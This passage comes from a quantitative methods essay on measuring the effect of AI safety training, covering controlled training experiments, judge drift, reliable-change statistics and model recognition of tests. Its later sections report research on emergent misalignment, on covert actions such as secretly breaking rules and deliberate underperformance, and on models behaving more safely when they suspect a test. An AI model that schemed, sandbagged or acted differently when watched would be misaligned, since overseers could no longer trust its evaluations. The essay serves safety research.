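| Without safety data | 60% | 66% |
| With safety data | 80% | 78% |

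The safety data adds 20 points on its own and 12 points alongside the coding data. The difference between these effects is called the interaction:

$$(78-66)-(80-60)=-8 \text{ points}.$$

This is the same arithmetic as difference-in-differences, but here it measures how much the coding data weakens the effect of the safety data. It doesn't require the parallel trends assumption because the developer has run all four combinations. If the released model was trained on both kinds of data, the effect of its safety data is 12 points, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give 18.

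A factorial design uses every run to estimate every ingredient's average effect, so it needs fewer runs than a separate experiment for each. But the number of combinations doubles with each ingredient, so testing every combination of ten would take 1,024 runs. Statisticians usually run a chosen fraction of the combinations and assume that interactions among three or more ingredients are small.

### Repeating runs with new seeds

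Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because the training seed changes details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning two small models on two harmless datasets, five times each with different seeds. They also did runs on the models' own answers, for a total of 150 checkpoints, and tested the checkpoints on 440 harmful requests.

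Fine-tuning on the human-written answers made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73 percent of the requests after training with one seed and 82 percent with another. Some of that gap arises because each model can randomly give a different answer when asked again.

Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 4. If a developer trains $K$ models with the treatment and $K$ without it, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is roughly

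$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/K}.$$

With $\sigma=4$, the margin is ±11 points for one run of each kind, ±6 for three and ±5 for five. These margins are somewhat too narrow when there are few runs, because the developer must also estimate $\sigma$. But they are based on the widest spread in the study, and most settings would vary less. Even so, a single pair of models could show a 10-point gain from safety training that has no effect, however many prompts the test contains.

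### Why base and instruct models are a poor substitute

Developers of open models often publish a "base" version, saved after pretraining, and an "instruct" version that has also had post-training. Both versions come from the same pretraining run, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because post-training includes much more than safety.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study of forecasting rather than safety, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They acknowledge that this comparison combines the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, instruction tuning, safety filtering and optimisation of the answer format. Meta did not release checkpoints from between these steps, so the researchers attribute their results to "post-training" as a whole.

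All four models continued 100 simulated epidemics, in which cases rise exponentially and then fall. At the longest horizon, the instruct version's error was more than ten times the base version's in 41 percent of the epidemics at the smaller size and 63 percent at the larger. This never happened on 100 series with steady linear growth. Merrill and colleagues tested the interaction between size and post-training as a difference-in-differences and found it highly significant. The factorial design therefore supports the claim that post-training harms these forecasts more in the larger model, but it does not identify which part of post-training is responsible.

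The comparison also needed an unusual test format, because base models do not reliably follow chat instructions. The researchers gave every model a bare list of numbers to continue. A safety test would face the same difficulty. A base model may fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't process the prompt as a request, and a judge could count that as safe.

### EMERGE: matched controls for harmful fine-tuning

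The EMERGE benchmark, which Domingues and colleagues released in November 2026, applies matched controls to many models. It measures emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. The treatment is harmful fine-tuning, the opposite of safety training, but the same design would work for both.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. Most of the datasets contained bad answers to ordinary questions, for example about finance, law or medicine. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers.

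The test covered eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 prompts. The researchers left out prompts on the subject of the training data to measure only wider effects, so giving more bad medical advice did not raise the score of a model trained on it. They expressed each change as a fraction of the most the behaviour could have worsened, with 0 meaning no change.

| Behaviour | Change in controls | Change after training on bad answers |
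|---|---|---|
| Deception | −0.114 | +0.429 |
| Discrimination | −0.007 | +0.236 |
| Anti-human sentiment | +0.002 | +0.232 |
| Hallucination | +0.029 | +0.254 |
| Abusive content | −0.001 | +0.213 |
| Dangerous content | −0.016 | +0.175 |
| Sycophancy | 0.000 | +0.127 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | −0.021 | +0.042 |

Loss of capability could distort the results for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, because the judges compare those answers with a reference and a less capable model makes more mistakes. The average change on these four behaviours was 0.261 after training on bad answers and −0.023 in the controls, compared with 0.233 and −0.023 across all eight behaviours. Capability fell by 1.36 percentage points after training on bad answers and rose by 0.14 in the controls. This 1.5-point difference is too small to plausibly explain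 the gap of 0.28 on the four behaviours.

The choice of baseline can substantially change the measured effect of training, as it did for deception. Relative to the starting model, training on bad answers raised deception by 0.429, and training on good answers to the same prompts lowered it by 0.114. The effect of training on bad answers instead of good ones was therefore 0.543.

The insecure code dataset had no properly matched control, so the study used a set of secure code with less than 5 percent of prompts in common. Training on the secure code shifted the model Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, while no other control in the study produced a shift above 0.090. For this model, some of the misbehaviour that appears to come from insecure code may come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

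Ministral-3-14B also had the largest average shift after harmful training, 0.565, but it lost 6.67 points of capability, so part of its shift may be a loss of competence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed (0.001). Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method did not change parts of this model's unusual architecture. The same recipe can be a weaker treatment for one model than for another, and a safety technique that seems to do nothing may not have changed the relevant weights.

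Earlier studies of emergent misalignment usually reported a single rate, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. This rate correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall size of the change, but it did not show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, even though their discrimination had risen by 0.18. A developer that reports only one safe-response rate after safety training could also miss such changes.

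EMERGE's main weakness is that it trained each model on each dataset only once. The published interval for Ministral-3-14B, from 0.560 to 0.569, accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the training seed. Each model's average combines 13 runs, which cancels some of the chance variation. If single runs varied by about 0.04, as in the widest case from Fraser and colleagues, the margin of error on such an average would be about ±0.02. The order of the four models between 0.197 and 0.236 would then be uncertain, but the gap between harmful training and the controls would not be in doubt, because it is based on about a hundred pairs.

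To adapt the design to safety training, a developer would train one copy of a model on harmful requests with safe answers and another on the same requests with the model's own earlier answers. The EMERGE controls became hardly any safer after training on good answers, but they cannot replace this experiment because most of their training prompts were ordinary questions rather than harmful requests.

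### Safety data in pretraining

Three experiments from 2026 come closer to safety training by varying the text a model is trained on before it is trained as an assistant. In the largest, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI system. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the AI-related text. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then tested whether each model chose an aligned or a misaligned action.

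| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of documents covered the same scenarios in similar numbers, so they act as matched controls for each other. The gap between 51 and 9 percent therefore reflects how the AI in the documents behaved, not the presence of extra text about AI.

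A fifth model combined filtering with the documents about well-behaved AI, which completes a two-by-two factorial design. It performed about as well as the model with the documents alone, so filtering removed 14 points of misalignment by itself but almost none when the documents were also used. The separate effects of filtering (14 points) and the documents (36 points) can't simply be added, because they sum to 50 points and the unfiltered model showed only 45 points of misalignment.

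All the main models then received identical post-training. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI did worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but better afterwards. The error bars cover eight variations of the prompt, not repeated pretraining runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

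In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20 percent or after 60 percent of training. This data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals, and tags marking harmful text. A fourth model received none of it and was trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe.

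With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model with only safe text was the least safe. The differences were clearest after further harmless training on mathematics, when the models that started at 0 or 20 percent were the safest. With a decoding method that uses the tags to discard risky continuations, starting at 0 percent worked best. Early safety data caused little or no extra refusal of harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

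None of the four models trained on ordinary unfiltered text, so the experiment compares safety strategies with one another and does not estimate the effect of safety data against doing nothing. Starting safety data later may also mean using less of it in total, which would change timing and quantity together. The charts of attack success show variation over five seeds, but these appear to be repeated samples of answers from one model rather than five pretraining runs.

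Lu and colleagues studied the last text a model is trained on before post-training. They started with a version of the open model OLMo-2-1B trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each of the six branches on its own final 500 million tokens. All branches then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, followed by the same preference learning for general helpfulness.

After instruction tuning, the branches that had ended on web text and on safety text were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and following instructions. Preference learning then eroded their refusals of harmful requests by different amounts. Lu and colleagues call the difference "protection":

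$$\underbrace{32.2}_{\text{points lost, web}}-\underbrace{24.0}_{\text{points lost, safety}}=8.2 \text{ points}.$$

This is a difference-in-differences within a controlled experiment. Since the branches started with similar scores, comparing only their final scores would give much the same answer. A developer who had tested only after instruction tuning would have concluded that the safety text had no effect.

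Of the other sources, synthetic educational text gave partial protection and the rest gave little or none. The gap between web and safety text also appeared when the researchers replaced preference learning with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, where the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. Across three seeds, the 8.2-point figure had a standard deviation of 0.9, but the researchers repeated only the later training and the testing, not the final window.

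The branch that ended on safety text refused more often but was not clearly safer. A harmful-content classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two branches. The branch that ended on safety text also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on capability.

Sam and colleagues favour introducing safety data early, while Lu and colleagues found that safety text protected refusals only when it came last. In a test of order, branches trained on safety text and then web text lost an average of 36 points of refusal, compared with 21 for the reverse order. But in the experiment by Sam and colleagues, every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. Both results would follow if continuing safety data to the end matters most. A factorial experiment that independently varied when safety data starts and ends could test that explanation.

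### Whether safety training survives in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested the order of post-training steps in agents. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one task, a user requests "a larger dosage" of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient without saying how much. Before additional safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's existing order. Afterwards, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

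Plaut trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of five sequences: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and both together. With two training strengths, two sizes for the trainable part of the model, two judges and three seeds, this made 480 combinations. Each model was trained on one judge's scores and tested on the other's, which guards against models merely learning one judge's preferences. Each seed also used a new split of the tasks into training and test sets, so the variation between seeds includes the choice of tasks.

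The main measure is the share of the safety gain that remains after helpfulness training:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety after both steps}-\text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only}-\text{safety after helpfulness only}}.$$

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training preserved all of the gain from earlier safety training, and 0 means that it preserved none. The average was 0.84 at both strengths of training, with 95 percent intervals of 0.79 to 0.90 and 0.76 to 0.94. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier helpfulness gain, leaving values of 0.11 and 0.04.

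In Lu and colleagues' chat models, by contrast, preference learning for helpfulness lowered refusal by 24 to 32 points. The measured outcomes differ, since asking for a missing dose makes an agent both safer and more useful, while refusing a request does not. Plaut offers a similar explanation, that good behaviour on the two goals may overlap, but has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo anything. A control that gave an equally safe model stronger helpfulness training would help distinguish these explanations.

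### Cost, model size and access

Critics of controlled experiments object first to the computing time they require. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Repeating two of their conditions with three seeds each would take 120,000 hours, for a model far smaller than those leading companies sell. Plaut's experiment involved only post-training but still took about 400 days of processor time, and the available hardware could not train all of a model's weights.

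Training runs can share most of their compute if they split late. The six branches in the study by Lu and colleagues shared 99 percent of their pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 10 percent of base training captured most of the benefit, so future experiments could reuse the first 90 percent. Experiments on post-training alone need even less compute. However, an experiment that splits late can only measure the effects of training changes made after the split.

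Developers can also save money by experimenting on small models, but effects do not always carry over. Lu and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and split it at later points in its pretraining. The protection from the same 500 million tokens of safety text fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. (The first figure is higher than 8.2 because it includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.) With three seeds and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the 3.0-point figure is compatible with no effect. The protection seems to depend on the safety text's share of all the training so far, since shrinking the window at the first split also weakened the effect. A result from a briefly trained model could therefore mislead a developer whose models train on trillions of tokens.

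Model size has no consistent effect in these studies. Post-training harmed forecasts more in the larger of the two Llama models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and susceptibility to harmful fine-tuning. Repeating an experiment at three or four sizes would show whether an effect is stable enough to extrapolate. A small model can also lack the behaviour being studied. For example, an experiment on a small model cannot show whether safety training reduces a kind of deception that occurs only in more capable models.

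Access is the hardest problem for outsiders. They can add training to an open model, but they can't remove training its developer has already done. Plaut's four models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the experiment measured the effect of additional safety training. Outsiders can leave out part of the training from the start only with fully open models such as OLMo-2.

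No developer appears to have published a controlled experiment that isolates the effect of a leading model's entire safety training. A developer that ran one could publish scores for the versions with and without safety training, for every seed and with the same prompts and judge, without releasing any weights. It could also let outside testers question both versions, much as OpenAI let SecureBio test several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. Producing a version without the safety data would require at least one extra training run, and that version would need tight security because it might answer dangerous requests.

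## The view that the measuring instrument must be checked first

Even a perfectly controlled training experiment needs a judge to score the models' answers, so it estimates the effect of the training on whatever that judge measures. If "safe" means different things in the first and second scores, the difference between them has no clear interpretation, and adding a comparison group or more training seeds won't fix that. Supporters of this view conclude that researchers should check the judge before arguing about design, because every design in the previous sections starts from the safe-response rate.

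Proponents of this view want two equally safe answers to have the same expected score, whichever model wrote them and whenever the judge graded them. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. It can fail because the judge changes, the trained model writes in a style that the judge misreads, or training alters how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents, found that rewording a judge's grading policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond the judge's ordinary variation. Between 18 and 43 percent of all the flips under such rewording were in unambiguous cases.

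### When a comparison group cancels a change of judge

Let $p$ be the true share of safe answers. A judge passes a share $s$ of the safe answers and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the unsafe ones. The safe-response rate it reports is then

$$S = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + k\,p,\qquad k=s-f.$$

The number $k$ measures how well the judge separates safe answers from unsafe ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to safety.

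Suppose the rates in the earlier worked example were the true ones, so that safe answers rose from 70 to 88 percent on cyberattack requests and from 72 to 80 percent on fraud requests. An old judge, with $f_0$ and $k_0$, grades the answers from before the training, and a new judge, with $f_1$ and $k_1$, grades those from after it. The difference-in-differences is

$$\big[(f_1+88k_1)-(f_0+70k_0)\big]-\big[(f_1+80k_1)-(f_0+72k_0)\big]=8k_1+2k_0.$$

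Both $f$ terms cancel, so if the new judge passes 5 percentage points more of both safe and unsafe answers, the comparison group removes the whole change. The $k$ terms remain and can distort the estimate. Two perfect judges give the true effect of 10 points, but if $k$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the estimate is only 5.6 points.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both groups. Safety training can easily break this assumption. Suppose the trained model opens its answers about cyberattacks with a warning, and the judge passes some harmful answers because of it, adding 6 points to the score on those requests alone. If the judge makes no other errors, the estimate becomes 16 points instead of 10. Using the same judge throughout would not help, because the answers have changed. The fraud requests do not correct the error either, because the answers to them have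 no such warnings.

Judges are more accurate on some models' answers than on others'. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that one widely used judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, was right as little as 45 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests, and up to 58 percent on a larger Gemma model's. Human graders rated half the answers harmful, so accuracy equals $(1+k)/2$, which gives $k=-0.10$ for the Llama model and $k=0.16$ for the Gemma model. With values like these, a true gain of 10 points would lower the Llama model's score by 1 point and raise the Gemma model's by 1.6. These are extremes from a study designed to strain judges, but a developer can't know how close its own judge is to them without checking it on its own model's answers.

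### What a new judge version does to the scores

Two pre-registered studies from 2026 measured what happens when a newer version of a model takes over as judge. Neither concerned safety. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) took three pairs of open models with fixed weights and had the old and new version in each pair score the same machine-learning research proposals. They used 48 "anchors", some chosen to be clearly sound or clearly flawed, as a small audit, and checked it against a wider pool of 220 to 300 proposals. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores.

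| Change of judge | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the wider pool | Top 30% of proposals that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the last column is noise, because the same judge picks a somewhat different top 30 percent on a second pass. The new version added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

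The average shift poorly describes how two of the three judges changed. The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the pool the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list defects. In the terms used above, its $k$ had collapsed. The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. If the treated items in a difference-in-differences were mostly strong and the comparison items mostly weak, this change of judge alone would produce an apparent effect of 1.23 standard deviations.

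Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 commercially hosted models grade 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel allowed five comparisons between versions.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
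| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and they had no consistent direction, even among the Sonnet models. Because the models ran on a hosted platform, a change may come from the software around a model as well as from its weights.

Developers often validate a judge by its correlation with human graders, but that check would have missed most of this. All 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, while their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but no closer to the human ones. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable partway through the study, so anyone who had used it for an earlier set of scores could not have used it again.

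Safety researchers face the same problem. A reader of *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a LessWrong post discussed below, found a project note recording that a judge had become unavailable and that different judges had graded different training stages. The reader suspected that the change of judge had contributed to a large jump between two stages. According to the reply, the note was out of date and the published results all came from one judge.

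### Incoherent answers that a judge reads as unsafe

A judge can also fail because training has damaged the model it is grading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five harmless datasets. This was ordinary fine-tuning for tasks such as school mathematics, not safety training. They then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from existing safety benchmarks and graded the answers with two judges. Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful answers, and the SORRY-Bench evaluator classified each answer by whether it complied with the request.

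Two of the datasets taught the models to reply with a single letter or word, and some models kept doing so on safety prompts. One prompt described a murder and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence. A model fine-tuned on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the answer unsafe. For Qwen 3 4B, the share of answers marked harmful rose from 27 to 49 percent after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions but fell to 5 percent after fine-tuning on true-or-false ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the large changes on these two datasets to incoherent answers and an unreliable judge.

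A loss of capability can raise or lower a safety score, depending on the judge. AgentHarm, for example, counts failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the answers' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, alongside every safety score. High perplexity suggests that the answers may be incoherent.

The two judges also disagreed about coherent answers. Models fine-tuned for general instructions usually complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because a model can answer an unsafe prompt without giving dangerous help. For the smallest Llama model, the share of harmful answers often fell during fine-tuning while compliance rose, so the harm judge would have shown the model becoming safer and the compliance judge would have shown it becoming less safe. The choice of prompts could also change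 the direction of the result. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more on prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

Better causal design would not settle such disagreements, because each judge may be correctly measuring a different outcome. A developer has to decide beforehand whether its training is meant to reduce compliance or harm. OpenAI changed that aim when it moved from refusals to safe-completions, so a refusal rate from before the move and a harm rate from after it measure different things.

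### Separating a change from measurement noise

Even with a sound judge, a model may answer the same prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves by a few points during therapy. Their standard tool, the reliable change index, compares the change with the amount that measurement error alone would produce:

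$$\text{RCI}=\frac{\text{second score}-\text{first score}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

If nothing has changed and the errors follow a normal distribution, the index falls outside ±1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Psychologists call a change beyond that threshold reliable.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to new versions of open models, using 2,000 knowledge questions and ten answers to each. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the typical errors in a question's score were 0.058 and 0.062, so the standard error of the difference was $\sqrt{0.058^2+0.062^2}\approx0.085$. If the old version answers a question correctly 4 times out of 10 and the new version 6 times, the index is

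$$\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.085}\approx 2.35,$$

which counts as a reliable improvement. A rise from 4 to 5 gives 1.18, which does not.

The verdict on the first question is doubtful because the standard error of 0.085 is an average over all 2,000 questions, including many that the models always got right or always got wrong. Ten independent answers to a question of medium difficulty vary much more. The binomial formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/10+0.6\times0.4/10}\approx0.22$ for this question, which lowers the index to 0.9. A developer would need about 47 answers from each version to establish a change from 40 to 60 percent on one prompt. Cacioli acknowledges that using a shared error is a limitation, but reports that using separate errors for different levels of difficulty found more reliable changes.

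Noise is a less likely explanation for the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy reliably rose on 15.3 percent of the questions and reliably fell on 12.7 percent. The median change among these questions was 0.90, or nine answers in ten. A developer could use the same calculation on safety prompts to find which ones had become less safe even though the average had improved.

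The index accounts only for random error. If a new judge passes a type of answer that the old one failed, scores on the prompts that produce such answers will change consistently, and the index will classify the change as reliable.

### When the model recognises the test

A safety score can also accurately record behaviour that occurs only in tests. The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent.

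The model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers therefore varied this awareness by inserting or removing such passages, an experiment that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also describes. The model took covert actions less often when it reasoned that it was in a test and more often when it did not. OpenAI and Apollo Research concluded that test recognition might account for part of the fall in covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent.

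Simple arithmetic limits how large that part could be. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the trained model believes it is in a test, and $u$ the rate of covert actions in the remaining runs. Since recognition makes covert actions rarer, $u$ must have been at least 13 percent before the training. If the training did nothing for those runs, then even with no covert actions at all in recognised tests, a final rate of 0.4 percent requires

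$$(1-q)\times 13 \le 0.4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ge 0.97.$$

The training must also have improved the model's behaviour in tests it did not recognise, unless it recognised at least 97 percent of all the tests. Nobody can rule out such a high recognition rate by reading the model's reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Newer evidence shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to add a harmless feature to computer code more often in tests than in ordinary use.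 After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the gap between tests and ordinary use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other. The experiment shows that this behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour arises, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

Ordinary training can also increase recognition of tests, so it may be a confounder. Three studies followed the open OLMo 3 models through post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found at least weak signs of recognition in 0.9 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers after pretraining, 3.4 percent after instruction tuning, 3.8 percent after preference learning and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning model. The LessWrong post on OLMo 3 and *Disentangling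 Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also found a rise during the final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Preference learning sharply reduced recognition in the post but hardly changed it in the study by Feng and colleagues. If reinforcement learning for reasoning takes place between two safety measurements, it could raise the second score by making the model better at spotting tests.

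Spoken recognition of a test probably has little effect on average scores in open models. The LessWrong post cites a study by the company Goodfire and the UK institute in which 3 to 6 percent of answers mentioned a test, and those answers refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. At the top of both ranges, spoken recognition would add $0.06\times18\approx1.1$ percentage points to the overall refusal rate, though unspoken recognition could add more.

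Recognising a test does not always make a model more cautious, either. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted and removed test-aware sentences in open reasoning models and, unlike OpenAI and Apollo Research, found little effect on behaviour, according to a draft technical report by Jonnalagadda (2026).

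A developer can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and then test it again, but the suppression may also weaken safe behaviour directly. Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's internal activity, and the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Feng and colleagues held 5,000 neurons at their usual values for reasoning that does not mention a test. Mentions of testing fell from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent of answers to at most 1.4 percent. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even where the model would not have mentioned a test anyway. About half of this fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, and the loss of the written mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent. A 10-point fall in refusals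 in such a retest therefore does not show that recognition had inflated the original score by 10 points.

Making the tests more realistic avoids interfering with the model. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. With this method, unspoken signs that the model recognized it was being tested appeared more often in tests than in real traffic, and rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic reduced those signs. Researchers cannot check the method against what the model actually believed, but they can report its results for the models before and after safety training and see whether recognition rose along with the score.

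### Practical checks

An imperfect instrument can still detect a large effect. If rewording a policy flips at most 9.1 percent of verdicts, rewording alone cannot produce a gap as large as the 32.5 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though it could easily produce one as small as the 0.99 points between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai. The smaller the reported gain, the more a developer needs the following checks.

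If the judge version changed between measurements, the easiest fix is to regrade the old model's saved answers with the new judge. The new judge then grades both models' answers in random order and without the models' names, which removes the effect of the version change. If the old judge is still available, grading the new answers with it as well shows whether the estimate depends on the choice of judge. Neither step helps if both judges misgrade answers because of the trained model's style.

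A developer can detect a change in the judge by grading a fixed set of anchor items with both versions. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86 percent of the time, while the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls to check for different kinds of failure in turn. If the scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the new judge. If the order of the items has changed more than chance would explain, the developer should regrade all the old answers or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, the developer can adjust the scores. For a safety test, the anchors should include refusals, partial answers with warnings, incoherent answers and plainly harmful ones, from models both with and without the safety training.

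Anchors with human grades can also correct the average. Calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline, and the remaining error was within about 13 points in 95 percent of simulated cases. Across all the judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 to 160 points. This calibration therefore helps more with a before-and-after average than with verdicts on individual answers.

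Only human grading of the models' actual answers can show whether the judge misreads the trained model. People should grade a random sample of the answers that the judge passed and another of those it failed, separately for each model. If $a$ is the share of passed answers that people consider safe, and $b$ the share of failed answers that they consider safe, the corrected rate is

$$\hat p = a\,S+b\,(1-S).$$

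Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of answers as safe before the training and 88 percent after it. Human graders agree with the judge on every answer it failed, so $b=0$, but they find that only 95 percent of the passed answers are safe before the training and 91 percent after it, because more of the harmful answers now come with warnings. Correcting for this gives safe rates of 66.5 and 80.1 percent, which reduces the gain from 18 points to about 13.6. With 200 passed answers graded for each model, sampling error in the human grades alone adds a margin of roughly ±4 points. The graders also need the same written definition of a safe answer for both models, and should not know which model wrote each answer.

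## Does the comparison group show what would have happened anyway?

Even with accurately graded answers, difference-in-differences gives the effect of safety training only if parallel trends holds, which nobody can verify directly. Economists have spent decades learning where the assumption tends to fail, and most of those failures have an equivalent in safety training.

### The scale can reverse the result

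Suppose the safe-response rate rises from 50 to 70 percent on the prompts that the training targeted, and from 85 to 95 percent on untargeted prompts. In percentage points, the training seems to have worked:

$$(70-50)-(95-85)=+10.$$

A point is harder to gain near 100 percent, so statisticians often measure rates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of safe to unsafe answers. On that scale the estimate is negative:

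$$\left[\ln\tfrac{70}{30}-\ln\tfrac{50}{50}\right]-\left[\ln\tfrac{95}{5}-\ln\tfrac{85}{15}\right]\approx 0.85-1.21=-0.36.$$

A third option is to ask how much of the remaining room for improvement each group used up:

$$\text{share of remaining room}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100-\text{before}}.$$

The targeted prompts gained 20 of a possible 50 points (0.40), and the untargeted prompts gained 10 of a possible 15 (0.67). The difference is −0.27.

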